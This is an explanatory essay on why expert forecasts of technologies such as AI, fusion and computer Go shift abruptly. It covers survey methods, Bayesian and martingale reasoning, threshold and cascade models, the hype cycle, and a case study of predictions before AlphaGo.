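# How expert communities abruptly revise their expectations of a technology, and what triggers the change

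## What a change in expert expectations is and how it is measured

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a computer would need perhaps ten more years to beat a top professional on equal terms. Less than two years later, *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced a Google DeepMind program that had beaten one professional. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

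Experts have changed their minds just as quickly about other technologies, including machine translation, self-driving cars, fusion power and the use of AI in mathematics. Expectations can fall as well as rise, and researchers and funders have given up on things they had thought were a few years off. Governments, companies and scientists plan around expert opinion, so a ten-year shift in forecasts within a few months can leave their plans badly out of date. Comparing these changes across fields requires a few consistently defined terms.

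### Milestones, timelines and medians

A milestone is an event described precisely enough that people can later agree whether it has happened, such as a program beating a top professional at Go without a handicap. "Computers become intelligent" is too vague to qualify. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected predictions of human-level AI and found both precise and vague ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) by 2029 needed no interpretation. A forecast of an "Omega point" in 2040 needed a careful reading to establish what would count as one.

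Experts' forecasts depend on how a milestone is worded, even when two milestones sound alike. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI researchers in 2023. They asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They asked 774 when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

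A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will reach a stated milestone. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years. An engineer might give a milestone a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Her median forecast is 2045, the date by which she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. A group's median forecast is the middle date when its members' forecasts are sorted from earliest to latest. The mean can be misleading because some answers can be extremely late, and these pull it later. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2014) let respondents pick any year up to 5000. Among respondents from one conference on the theory of AI, the dates given for a 50% chance had a median of 2048 and a mean of 2092.

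Researchers combine a group's answers in different ways. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, take the median across people of each of the two numbers that determine a curve's shape. For the same 2016 answers, the first method gives 2061 and the second gives 2058, so the choice of method alone can shift the forecast by three years.

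Some published medians also assume that the technology will arrive. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, software that outdoes a strong professional at nearly all desk work). Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. That implies a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so the overall chance reaches 50% later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065 on the panel's figures.

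A revision is a shift in a stated timeline, earlier or later, between two dates. In everyday speech, "consensus" means agreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the Delphi method, which seeks agreement by having experts answer anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers, and answer again. Economists also use "consensus forecast", as in the reference work *Forecasting* (2020), for the aggregate of a panel's forecasts, however far apart the members are. This weaker sense fits technology better. If half a field expects a milestone in 2030 and half in 2070, a few people switching from one date to the other can move the median by decades.

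### Always thirty years away

People often say how many years away they expect a technology to be, rather than naming a date. Someone who said "thirty years away" in 1990 expected the technology in 2020, and someone who said it in 2020 expected it in 2050. If forecasters give the same number every year, the date they expect becomes a year later each year. To keep the date fixed, they have to reduce the number by one each year.

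Predicted dates can slip faster than that. A veteran of sixty years in fusion research recalled in Physics Today that the reactor was expected to be ten years away when the research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and so on. On that pattern, the predicted date moves two years later for every year that passes.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, fitted curves to 45 published remarks on that question from 1985 to 2022. By their fit, fusion was 19.3 years away in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. These figures imply arrival dates of roughly 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. They interpret the last drop in years remaining as accelerating progress, but the wait shortened by ten years because ten years passed, while the expected date stayed the same. That is still an improvement on the earlier decades,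 when the date slipped by 19 years and then by nine and a half.

Forecasters can reasonably keep predicting that a technology is the same number of years away. If the missing piece is an insight with about a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year, the median wait is thirty years, and it is still thirty years after decades of waiting, just as a radioactive atom gets no closer to decaying as it ages. Whether or not the forecasting is sound, the predicted date can move back in this way without any news. A sudden change of ten or twenty years needs some other explanation.

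### Technology, evidence and opinion

Accounts of a reversal tend to conflate sudden changes in the technology, in the public evidence about it, and in what experts say. Each can happen without the others.

A technology, the evidence about it, and the forecasts experts state can each change without the others. Suppose a battery company doubles the energy its cells hold and keeps the result secret until its patents are safe. The technology has improved, but the published tests and outsiders' forecasts are the same as before. Or suppose a hospital has used the same scan-reading software for three years when a statistician compares its readings with the patients' later diagnoses, finds that it matches the specialists, and posts the comparison where few radiologists look. The evidence is much better, but the software hasn't changed and radiologists still say that software this good is ten years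 off. Finally, suppose most people in a field privately expect a working device in ten years but say thirty, because thirty sounds sober. A respected professor says "ten" at the annual meeting, and within a month half the field is saying it too, though nobody has built or measured anything new.

Some data support the professor's case. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems with experiences of their own, asked AI research and policy experts to guess the median probability their own group would give on a question of timing. Their average guess was 32%, but the actual median was 50%. Professional pressure may keep people from voicing short timelines, making those views seem rarer than they are. Another possible explanation is that people with short timelines were more likely to take part in the survey.

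Public evidence can move ahead of experts' forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. Later sets may prove harder, but about four years of expected progress happened almost at once.

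Experts who share the same evidence can still have different timelines. Epoch AI found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's test scores and still differ by decades over what those scores imply for the wider economy.

A turning point is a lasting change in the rate at which a technology improves. A trigger is the event or finding after which a community's stated expectations change, whether or not the technology has reached a turning point.

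### Where the record of opinion comes from

Studies of reversals have to infer beliefs from records, and the oldest kind is the quoted prediction, a remark in a paper, an interview or a speech. Armstrong and Sotala took 95 such predictions of human-level AI and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint where someone gave a range. The results of this method depend heavily on how researchers interpret each remark. Takeda and colleagues, for example, took the joke in a 2021 article that a working fusion reactor is "always just 30 years away" as a forecast of thirty years. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but AI Impacts, in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, traced that result to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how people had arrived at a prediction, not whether they were experts,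 and Kurzweil was in both groups. After the correction, people still tended to name a date 10 to 25 years ahead.

Repeated surveys put the same questions to a field at intervals, but different people answer each time, so the median can move because the respondents changed. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were among the most cited authors in AI, while 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose members might be expected to favour early dates. The conference group's median was 2040, against 2050 for the most cited authors. Grace and colleagues widened their survey from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023. They found that researchers from the original two venues answered much like the full sample, which removes most of the concern about venues.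 Of the people they contacted in 2023, 15% replied. They looked for signs that people who declined would have answered differently and found no large ones, though such checks are limited.

A matched panel avoids this by asking the same people twice. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The year by which this group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people even a fourteen-year shift was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute used a larger panel of 264 experts and skilled forecasters, who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again nine months later. On a ten-point scale, 74% of them stayed within one point of their first answer.

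Forecasting platforms, websites where people can enter and update forecasts at any time, can date a shift in opinion to the week, which no survey can do. But their participants select themselves, as they do in one-off open exercises. In one such exercise, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for HLMI among people who had joined its previous round was 2030, seventeen years earlier than the date from Grace and colleagues' sample of published researchers. Some of that gap comes from the exercise's later date and somewhat different definition, and some surely comes from who chooses to take part.

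In a market, people back their expectations with money. A contract that pays a dollar if a milestone is reached by a set date should trade near the probability of the event, but only when the date is close. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar due in twenty years is worth about 46 cents today, even if payment is certain. A low price on a distant milestone may therefore be weak evidence that traders doubt it will be reached.

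Behaviour is harder to fake than other evidence that experts have changed their expectations. A laboratory that abandons one method for another, or a ministry that cuts a programme, has acted on its change of mind. But funding also changes for other reasons. Paz-Soldan's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* describes how fusion funding surged after the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsed when oil prices fell in the late 1980s. Those budgets therefore partly reflect the price of oil, as well as any change in physicists' confidence.

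### When a revision counts as abrupt

A revision counts as abrupt when the expected date moves by several years for each year that passed between the two forecasts.

| Revision | Movement of the date | Time elapsed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, surveys of 2022 and 2023 | 13 years earlier | about 1 year | 13 |
| Go, from Coulom's guess to AlphaGo | 8 years earlier | about 2 years | 4 |
| A date that slips from 2040 to 2042 | 2 years later | 2 years | 1 |
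| HLMI, surveys of 2016 and 2022 | 1 year earlier | 6 years | 0.2 |

A forecast that is "always thirty years away" has a ratio of 1 in the later direction, and the fusion veteran's pattern gives a steady 2. Neither is abrupt. A ratio of 13 clearly is, and so is the ratio of about 11 obtained by using the fourteen months that actually separated the two surveys. No natural cut-off lies in between, and whether a ratio of 2 or 3 counts as abrupt is open to argument.

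The ratio needs some allowance for near milestones, because a forecast date cannot move earlier than the present. Coulom's guess was 2024, so by 2016 it could have moved at most eight years earlier, for a maximum ratio of 4.

Noise can also produce a large ratio. The forecast from Zhang and colleagues' matched panel moved fourteen years in a little over three, a ratio of about 4, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Small changes to the analysis code shifted Grace and colleagues' 2022 result from 2059 to 2060, and a one-year shift would look alarming between two forecasts made a month apart. A large ratio is worth explaining only when the movement is clearly bigger than the variation the method itself produces.

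The ratio also depends on which part of the forecast is used. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, but the date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. The test uses the median unless a source gives something else.

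## Theories of why forecasts, and whole communities, move suddenly

A forecast can change abruptly even when the forecaster's beliefs change gradually. A forecaster's median can jump ten years after a finding no stronger than two earlier ones that left it unchanged. The arithmetic is simplest for one person working alone and more complicated for a community, because its members watch one another.

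### Two routes to one machine

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that scaling up the existing method will be enough to build a certain machine, in which case it is about 2 years away. She thinks there is a 90% chance that someone must first invent a better method, in which case it is about 12 years away.

Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how far evidence should change a belief, has a convenient form in terms of odds:

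odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the fast route is the true one than if the slow one is. Her odds on the fast route start at 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Then a prototype does something she would expect to see 20 times as often on the fast route as on the slow one. Her odds become 20 to 9, a probability of 20/29, or 69%.

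Her mean wait falls from 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 11 years to 5.1. Her median drops from about 12 years to about 2, because almost none of her probability lies between the two clusters of dates. The median stays in the late cluster until the fast route's share of the probability passes one half, then jumps to the early one.

Three smaller findings, each with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, can change a forecast as much as one finding with a ratio of about 20, because the ratios multiply (2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7 ≈ 20).

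| Findings so far | Chance of the fast route | Mean wait | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 11.0 years | about 12 years |
| One | 23% | 9.7 years | about 12 years |
| Two | 45% | 7.5 years | about 12 years |
| Three | 69% | 5.1 years | about 2 years |

If three findings carry equal weight for a forecaster but her median moves only after the third, anyone tracking only the median would wrongly call the third finding the trigger and conclude that she had ignored the other two. Precursor signals can account for most of a reversal without changing the number that surveys publish.

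If expert medians jump because probability shifts from one cluster of dates to another, forecasters' full distributions should show two humps with a gap between them, and their 50% dates should jump while their 10% and 90% dates hardly move. The 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers fit this pattern a little, since the 50% date moved much further than the 10% date, but a single broad hump with a long tail could produce the same result. If a field's 10%, 50% and 90% dates all move ten years together, a shift between clusters can't be the whole explanation.

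### Why a sound forecast should not drift

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a prototype deserved a likelihood ratio of 20 or of 3. But probability theory also limits how a sound forecaster's beliefs can move, whatever the evidence turns out to be. The average of the probabilities she might hold next year, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it, must equal the probability she holds today. If the average were higher, she would already have reason to raise her forecast. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

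The rule allows the engineer to be almost sure that her forecast will fall. Suppose a prototype test is due next month, with a 40% chance of success if the fast route is the true one and a 2% chance if it is not. Since she now gives the fast route a 10% chance, the overall chance of success is 5.8%. Success would raise her forecast to 69%, and failure would lower it to 6.4%. She can therefore be 94% sure that next month's forecast will be slightly more pessimistic than today's. This is consistent with the rule because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, still average 10%.

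The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point with an election example in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99% sure who won, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become more confident. The 1% chance that their confidence will drop to zero balances the 99% chance that it will rise slightly.

The rule also allows for a technology that is always thirty years away because it needs a breakthrough with a 2.3% chance of arriving in any year. The mean wait is about 43 years. Each year without the breakthrough pushes the mean arrival date back by one year, and the breakthrough would pull it forward by about 42 years. Weighted by their probabilities, these shifts cancel out.

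An unlikely danger can also be likely to look worse for a while. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passenger's chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passenger will probably see no sign, and the chance of death will then rise to 10%, even though the passenger still expects to survive.

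A forecaster who follows the rule cannot think her probability is likely to rise a lot. Suppose she gives a milestone a 5% chance. If she expected to reach 50% in one case out of ten, those cases alone would contribute 0.1 × 50% = 5% to the average of her possible future forecasts. That average must equal her current 5%, so she would have to end at zero in all the other cases. Reaching 50% more often would push the average above 5%, so a sound 5% forecast should reach 50% at most one time in ten. In general, as Carlsmith puts it, nobody should see more than a 1/x chance of their probability growing x times.

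One famous reversal is too little evidence to call a whole field irrational under this bound. If a thousand experts move from 5% to 50% after watching the same event, they count as only one case. Famous reversals are also a biased sample, because forecasts that never moved attract little attention. A fair test would collect every milestone that experts once put at 5%, including the many that stayed there, and check whether more than a tenth ever reached 50%. The other sign of irrationality would be a predictable drift, with the same people moving in the same direction in survey after survey. Three such moves in a row would be weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads three times in a row one time in eight.

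Carlsmith suspects that people, himself included, often break the rule that a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, because a distant possibility does not feel real. He imagines someone in 2023 who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be frighteningly capable. If it is, this person will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. These figures imply 42% now, but the person says 10% because the model is still an abstraction. When it arrives and is as capable as expected, the person jumps to 50%. Carlsmith himself had given such a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2070 and the necessary AI systems a 65% chance. That implied about 8% once the systems existed, and he realised that he would be far more frightened than that.

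Researchers may likewise shorten their timelines after a demonstration they had expected, because they have now seen it. To test this, one could ask them beforehand how likely the demonstration is and what they will believe if it happens. If they end up believing what they said they would, seeing it had no effect beyond what they had predicted. The close-up judgement is not always better, however. Carlsmith's own counterexample is a passenger with a fear of flying, whose estimate of the risk of a crash wrongly rises on boarding.

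### How much movement is too much

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) use the martingale property to compare how much a forecaster's probability moves with how much her uncertainty falls. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in her probability, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is her current probability. Uncertainty is therefore largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a sound forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

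They illustrate this with two fair coins and the chance that both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin shows tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it shows heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, also 0.1875, and the two flips remove all of it.

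The proof takes one line of algebra. If p is today's probability and q is tomorrow's, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1) × (p − q). By the martingale property, q equals p on average, so the average of this expression is zero.

The starting probability thus determines how much total movement to expect by the time the answer is known. Someone who begins at 50% can expect 0.25, and someone who begins at 5% can expect 0.0475. Because changes are squared, a sudden change adds more to the total than a gradual one. Going from 10% to 60% in one step adds 0.25, while going there in five equal steps adds 0.05. The expected total is an average, so a sound forecaster will often exceed it, but she should rarely exceed it many times over. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if she starts at 50%, her total movement should exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Six swings between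 20% and 80% would exceed that. Opinion that swings up and down with each announcement is therefore better evidence of unsoundness than one big leap.

Forecasters do revise their forecasts too much, but only somewhat. Augenblick and Rabin examined over three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports-betting market moved by close to the justified amount. A 20% excess would not explain a timeline that moves by decades, although geopolitical questions that are soon resolved may be poor guides to technological ones that stay open for a generation. The average may also combine errors in both directions, since Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals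 and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

Technology timelines are usually given as dates, which makes it hard to judge whether a revision is too large. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so a change of 0.6 is large for anyone, but an expected date has no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be common among sound forecasters under some circumstances. Judging a revision therefore requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was, because the expected squared movement in the mean date must equal the expected fall in the variance of the forecaster's distribution. A forecaster with a standard deviation of 5 years has a variance of 25. Moving her mean by 20 years adds 400 to the squared movement, so she should do this at most 25/400 of the time, or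 one time in sixteen. With a standard deviation of 15 years, she could make the same move more than half the time. If a quoted prediction gives only a year, readers can't tell which case applies.

### Thresholds: when people wait for each other

The theories so far describe people who respond only to evidence, but in a community, what one person is willing to say also depends on what others have said.

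In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he will join. One person has a threshold of 0, another of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

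If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, one person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

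Granovetter used the riot only as an illustration, and his other examples include strikes, voting, the adoption of new products and walking out of a boring lecture. He did not discuss forecasts, but the model applies to them easily. A specialist who calls a technology imminent while her colleagues call it remote risks looking foolish, and the risk shrinks with every colleague who agrees. If a field has 100 such specialists, with thresholds from 0 to 99, one bold forecast converts everybody. If the specialist with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only the first forecaster speaks up, and the field appears almost unanimously sceptical even though everyone else is as ready to change as before.

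At each step, the share of people who have joined equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the number who had joined by the previous step. Granovetter applied this rule to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is a little below 12.2, about six people end up joining, but when it is a little above 12.2, nearly all 100 do, even though the average threshold is the same.

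Chance and friendship also affect whether a crowd acts. If many crowds of 100 come at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 51% of them will end with no rioters or only one, because they lack an instigator or a first follower. By the same reasoning, two conferences that draw on the same field could respond to the same news in opposite ways. People may give more weight to those they know. In Granovetter's example, a man with a threshold of 50% faces a crowd in which 48 of 100 have joined. If he counts friends double, and 15 of his 20 friends are among the 48, he perceives 52.5% participation and joins.

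If thresholds drive a reversal, public forecasts should change in a chain, starting with the boldest people, and comparable communities should end up with different forecasts after the same event. The theory would be weaker if groups that do not follow one another, such as specialists in two countries with separate journals and meetings, shifted by similar amounts in the same weeks. Some set of thresholds will fit any outcome after the fact, so to test the theory properly, researchers would have to ask people about their thresholds in advance.

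### Cascades: when people learn from each other's choices

In Granovetter's model, people join a riot once enough others have joined to make it feel safe. People may also follow others because they think the others know something. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that this can lead a whole population to ignore its own evidence, even if everyone reasons correctly.

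Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a new method that has a 50% chance of being worthwhile. Each has run a private trial that gives the right answer 75% of the time. Each can see what earlier colleagues chose but not their trial results.

- Ana has only her own trial, so she follows it. Say it succeeded, and she adopts the method.
- Ben infers that Ana's trial succeeded. If his did too, he adopts. If his failed, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. Say he adopts.
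- Chen sees two adoptions. Ana's trial certainly succeeded and Ben's probably did. Even if Chen's own trial failed, the odds still favour the method, at 58%. He adopts whatever his trial showed.
- Dana knows that Chen would have adopted in any case, so his choice tells her nothing. She is in the same position he was, and so is everyone after her.

Bikhchandani and colleagues describe an informational cascade, in which people choose in turn and see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Eventually they copy those choices whatever their own trials show. If each trial is 75% accurate, the population settles on the wrong choice 19% of the time, whereas a thousand researchers who pooled their results would almost never be wrong. Cascades also begin early. Even if trials are barely better than guesses, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people have chosen is below 0.1%.

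The resulting agreement is much more fragile than it looks. The odds in favour of the method are about 4 to 1 after Ana and Ben, and they are still 4 to 1 after a million people have adopted it. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that one public finding can break the cascade, even if it is less informative than a single private trial. It lowers the odds enough for people to start acting on their own results again. Occasional public findings also make people much more likely to end on the right choice. With an average of one finding per thousand people, the chance rises from 81% to 86%, and with ten per thousand it reaches 98%.

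Their real-life examples include expert communities. For decades, surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children, mostly without need and without controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938, some regions of England had half the national rate of tonsil removal and others had three times the national rate, and nobody could find any explanation except differences in medical opinion. They also expect scientific theories to spread this way, since few physicists can check the evidence for every major theory and most must rely on the reputation of those who accepted it early.

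Cascades are a more likely explanation of which methods scientists work on, or which projects an agency funds, than of the dates scientists give in surveys. Ana can only say yes or no, so her choice hides much of what she knows. A forecast such as "2041" reveals more, and researchers can publish their reasons too. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that, when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the correct one. An old consensus that holds up against several contrary public results is probably not a cascade, because a cascade stays as easy to overturn as it was at the start. Fear of punishment, or the practical advantages of doing what everyone else does, makes conformity stronger as it spreads.

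### Reputation and private doubt

Experts also have careers to protect. In a model by Scharfstein and Stein, which Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise, a manager copies the previous manager to seem competent. Forecasters have a similar incentive. If competent people tend to interpret evidence in the same way, agreeing with respected colleagues makes a forecaster look competent, and an error harms her reputation less when the whole field shares it. She may keep giving the common forecast after she has stopped believing it, and then change it when her colleagues change theirs. The gap between public forecasts and private beliefs should be smallest among people with little to lose, such as the retired, the tenured and the anonymous. If the same experts give the same dates in signed articles and in anonymous surveys, concern for reputation is not what keeps their forecasts from changing.

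The economist Timur Kuran studied a more extreme version of this gap in his work on political revolutions, beginning with *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). People who privately oppose a government pretend to support it, so each of them underestimates how many others oppose it too. As Bikhchandani and colleagues put it, once people believe the government will fall, they become more willing to oppose it openly. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, place Kuran among the theorists who explain collective behaviour by fear of social disapproval.

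A field of 100 specialists can get stuck in the same way. Suppose 60 of them privately expect a device within ten years, but each will say so only if she thinks at least 30 colleagues agree. Each guesses from public remarks that about 20 do, so all 60 keep quiet, and their silence keeps the guess at 20. Then someone takes an anonymous vote at the annual meeting and announces the result. All 60 are now willing to speak, and the published forecasts change within days, although nobody has learned anything new about the device. The AI experts who underestimated their own group's median made the same kind of error about their colleagues' views.

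If Kuran is right, anonymous surveys should show the new opinion well before public statements do. If anonymous answers are as sceptical as public ones right up to the trigger, there was no hidden majority. Experts' recollections that they had known all along are much weaker evidence, since people are bad at remembering what they used to believe.

The vote in the example works because everyone hears the result together. If the chairman had written to each specialist in confidence, each would have learned the same number without knowing whether the others had. Philosophers and economists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A demonstration on a stage or on television comes close to creating common knowledge, but a table in a paper's appendix does not, even if most of the field has read it.

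If publicity, and not only the strength of the evidence, moves a community, opinion should shift after a widely watched event even when a stronger result had been in print for months, and some of the people who shift should have already read that result. If a field changed its forecasts because of an obscure technical paper, before any public event, that would show that evidence can change forecasts without publicity.

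### Promises and money

Sociologists of technology observe that a forecast is often a bid for support. In his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, Harro van Lente described how a possibility can become an obligation. An engineer says that a device could work within ten years, and a ministry funds the work and writes the ten years into its programme. The project then has milestones and staff, and rival groups must promise as much to get any money. Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente (2006) drew such studies together in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* and argued that expectations help to bring about the future they describe, because they attract resources and coordinate people who would otherwise act separately.

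Obligations of this sort can keep a forecast unchanged for years. Nobody who depends on the programme gains by being first to say that the date will slip, so private confidence can fall a long way before the public date changes. When a review or a missed milestone forces the admission, funding and optimism fall together. AI Impacts found that past forecasters tended to predict human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead. That range would suit a fundraiser, because it is close enough to attract funding and too distant to be checked soon. It would also suit someone who has no idea when the technology will arrive, so the pattern is weak evidence of a fundraising motive.

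Confidence also depends on how close people are to the work. In his study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough". The people who managed or relied on the systems had fewer doubts than either the engineers who built them and knew their flaws or the outsiders who were hostile to the programme. If technology forecasts follow this pattern, managers and investors will probably revise their expectations more than laboratory scientists do when a technology falls short of what was promised.

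Two findings could undermine the sociological account. The first would be that people whose income depends on a technology forecast the same dates as equally knowledgeable people whose income does not. The second would be that funding regularly changes only after forecasts do. Funding would then be a consequence of expectations, and the account would not explain why expectations change.

### The hype cycle

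The best-known account of rising and falling expectations is the hype cycle from Gartner, a consulting firm. It has five stages: a technology trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. According to *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018), the curve combines expectations driven by hype, which surge and collapse early, with the maturity of the technology, which produces the later climb as the technology begins to work. The paper tries to explain the surge and collapse through contacts between individuals, who spread enthusiasm at first and disappointment once early products fall short.

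The hype cycle is the most plainly stated of these theories, because it gives an order of events that every technology is supposed to follow. A technology that spread widely without a collapse, or collapsed and never recovered, would count against it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the data did not fit Gartner's reports well. They suggested keeping the idea that expectations can peak, sink and recover, and building it into existing models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping the cycle itself.

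The Economist's *Free exchange* column, extending earlier work by the investor Michael Mullany, found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Many others came into wide use without these swings in sentiment. Of those that reached the despondency stage, six in ten never recovered.

A study by Kaivo-Oja, described in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), points the other way. It covered 151 emerging technologies and found that most passed through all five stages. The method may explain the disagreement. Gartner's analysts use their judgement to place each technology on a curve that is already drawn, so a technology that stays on the chart long enough will appear to follow it. A convincing test would measure expectations separately, for instance from dated forecasts or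 investment, and include the technologies that dropped off the chart.

The hype cycle is also hard to use while it is happening. In August 2024, Gartner placed generative AI just past the peak and heading down, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). Someone who took the curve literally would have expected a slump followed by success. But by The Economist's count, about four in ten technologies that fall into the trough recover.

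## Computer Go, 1997 to 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, thought a bright beginner could overtake Go programs within months. He told a New York Times reporter that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. The reporter wrote to him again in 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. In the resulting column, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, Hut admitted that he had been "way off".

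### What people predicted

Feng-hsiung Hsu, a key designer of Deep Blue, was more hopeful. In *Cracking Go* (2007), he argued that engineers could build a world-champion Go machine by brute force, the method that had worked for chess. DeepMind later built such a machine, but used a different method.

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery invited about 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, to celebrate the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. During a panel, someone asked when computers would beat people at Go. Ken Thompson, a co-inventor of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, recalled that at a chess event around 1980 everyone but him had been far too optimistic about a similar question. The moderator then asked the audience to vote by show of hands, starting at about ninety years and going down in steps of ten. A fair number of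 hands went up at ten years. Only one man chose less than ten, and people laughed. AlphaGo beat a professional a little over three years later.

The vote is a poor record of what computer scientists believed. Some people may have taken "ten years" to mean "within ten years", others "about ten years from now", and many never raised a hand. Thompson had also just warned them against optimism. The man who answered correctly mentioned progress in analysing facial expressions, so he may have relied little on knowledge of Go.

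David Levy, a chess master who won a 1968 bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, recalled in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he had expected human Go players to stay ahead of computers until about 2035. Rémi Coulom guessed ten years in a May 2014 interview with Wired. According to Slate's *A computer, Google's AlphaGo, has beaten a human Go champion. What's next?* (2016), Wired warned that even this might be too optimistic.

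Others expected the milestone much sooner. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs and concluded that they would overtake humans in four years, according to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2016). In early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take, and Bowling said five years at most.

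| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected date | Error, against March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | 2097 or later | at least 81 years too late |
| Levy | from the 1990s | about 2035 | 19 years too late |
| Yamashita | 2011 | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | about 2024 | 8 years too late |
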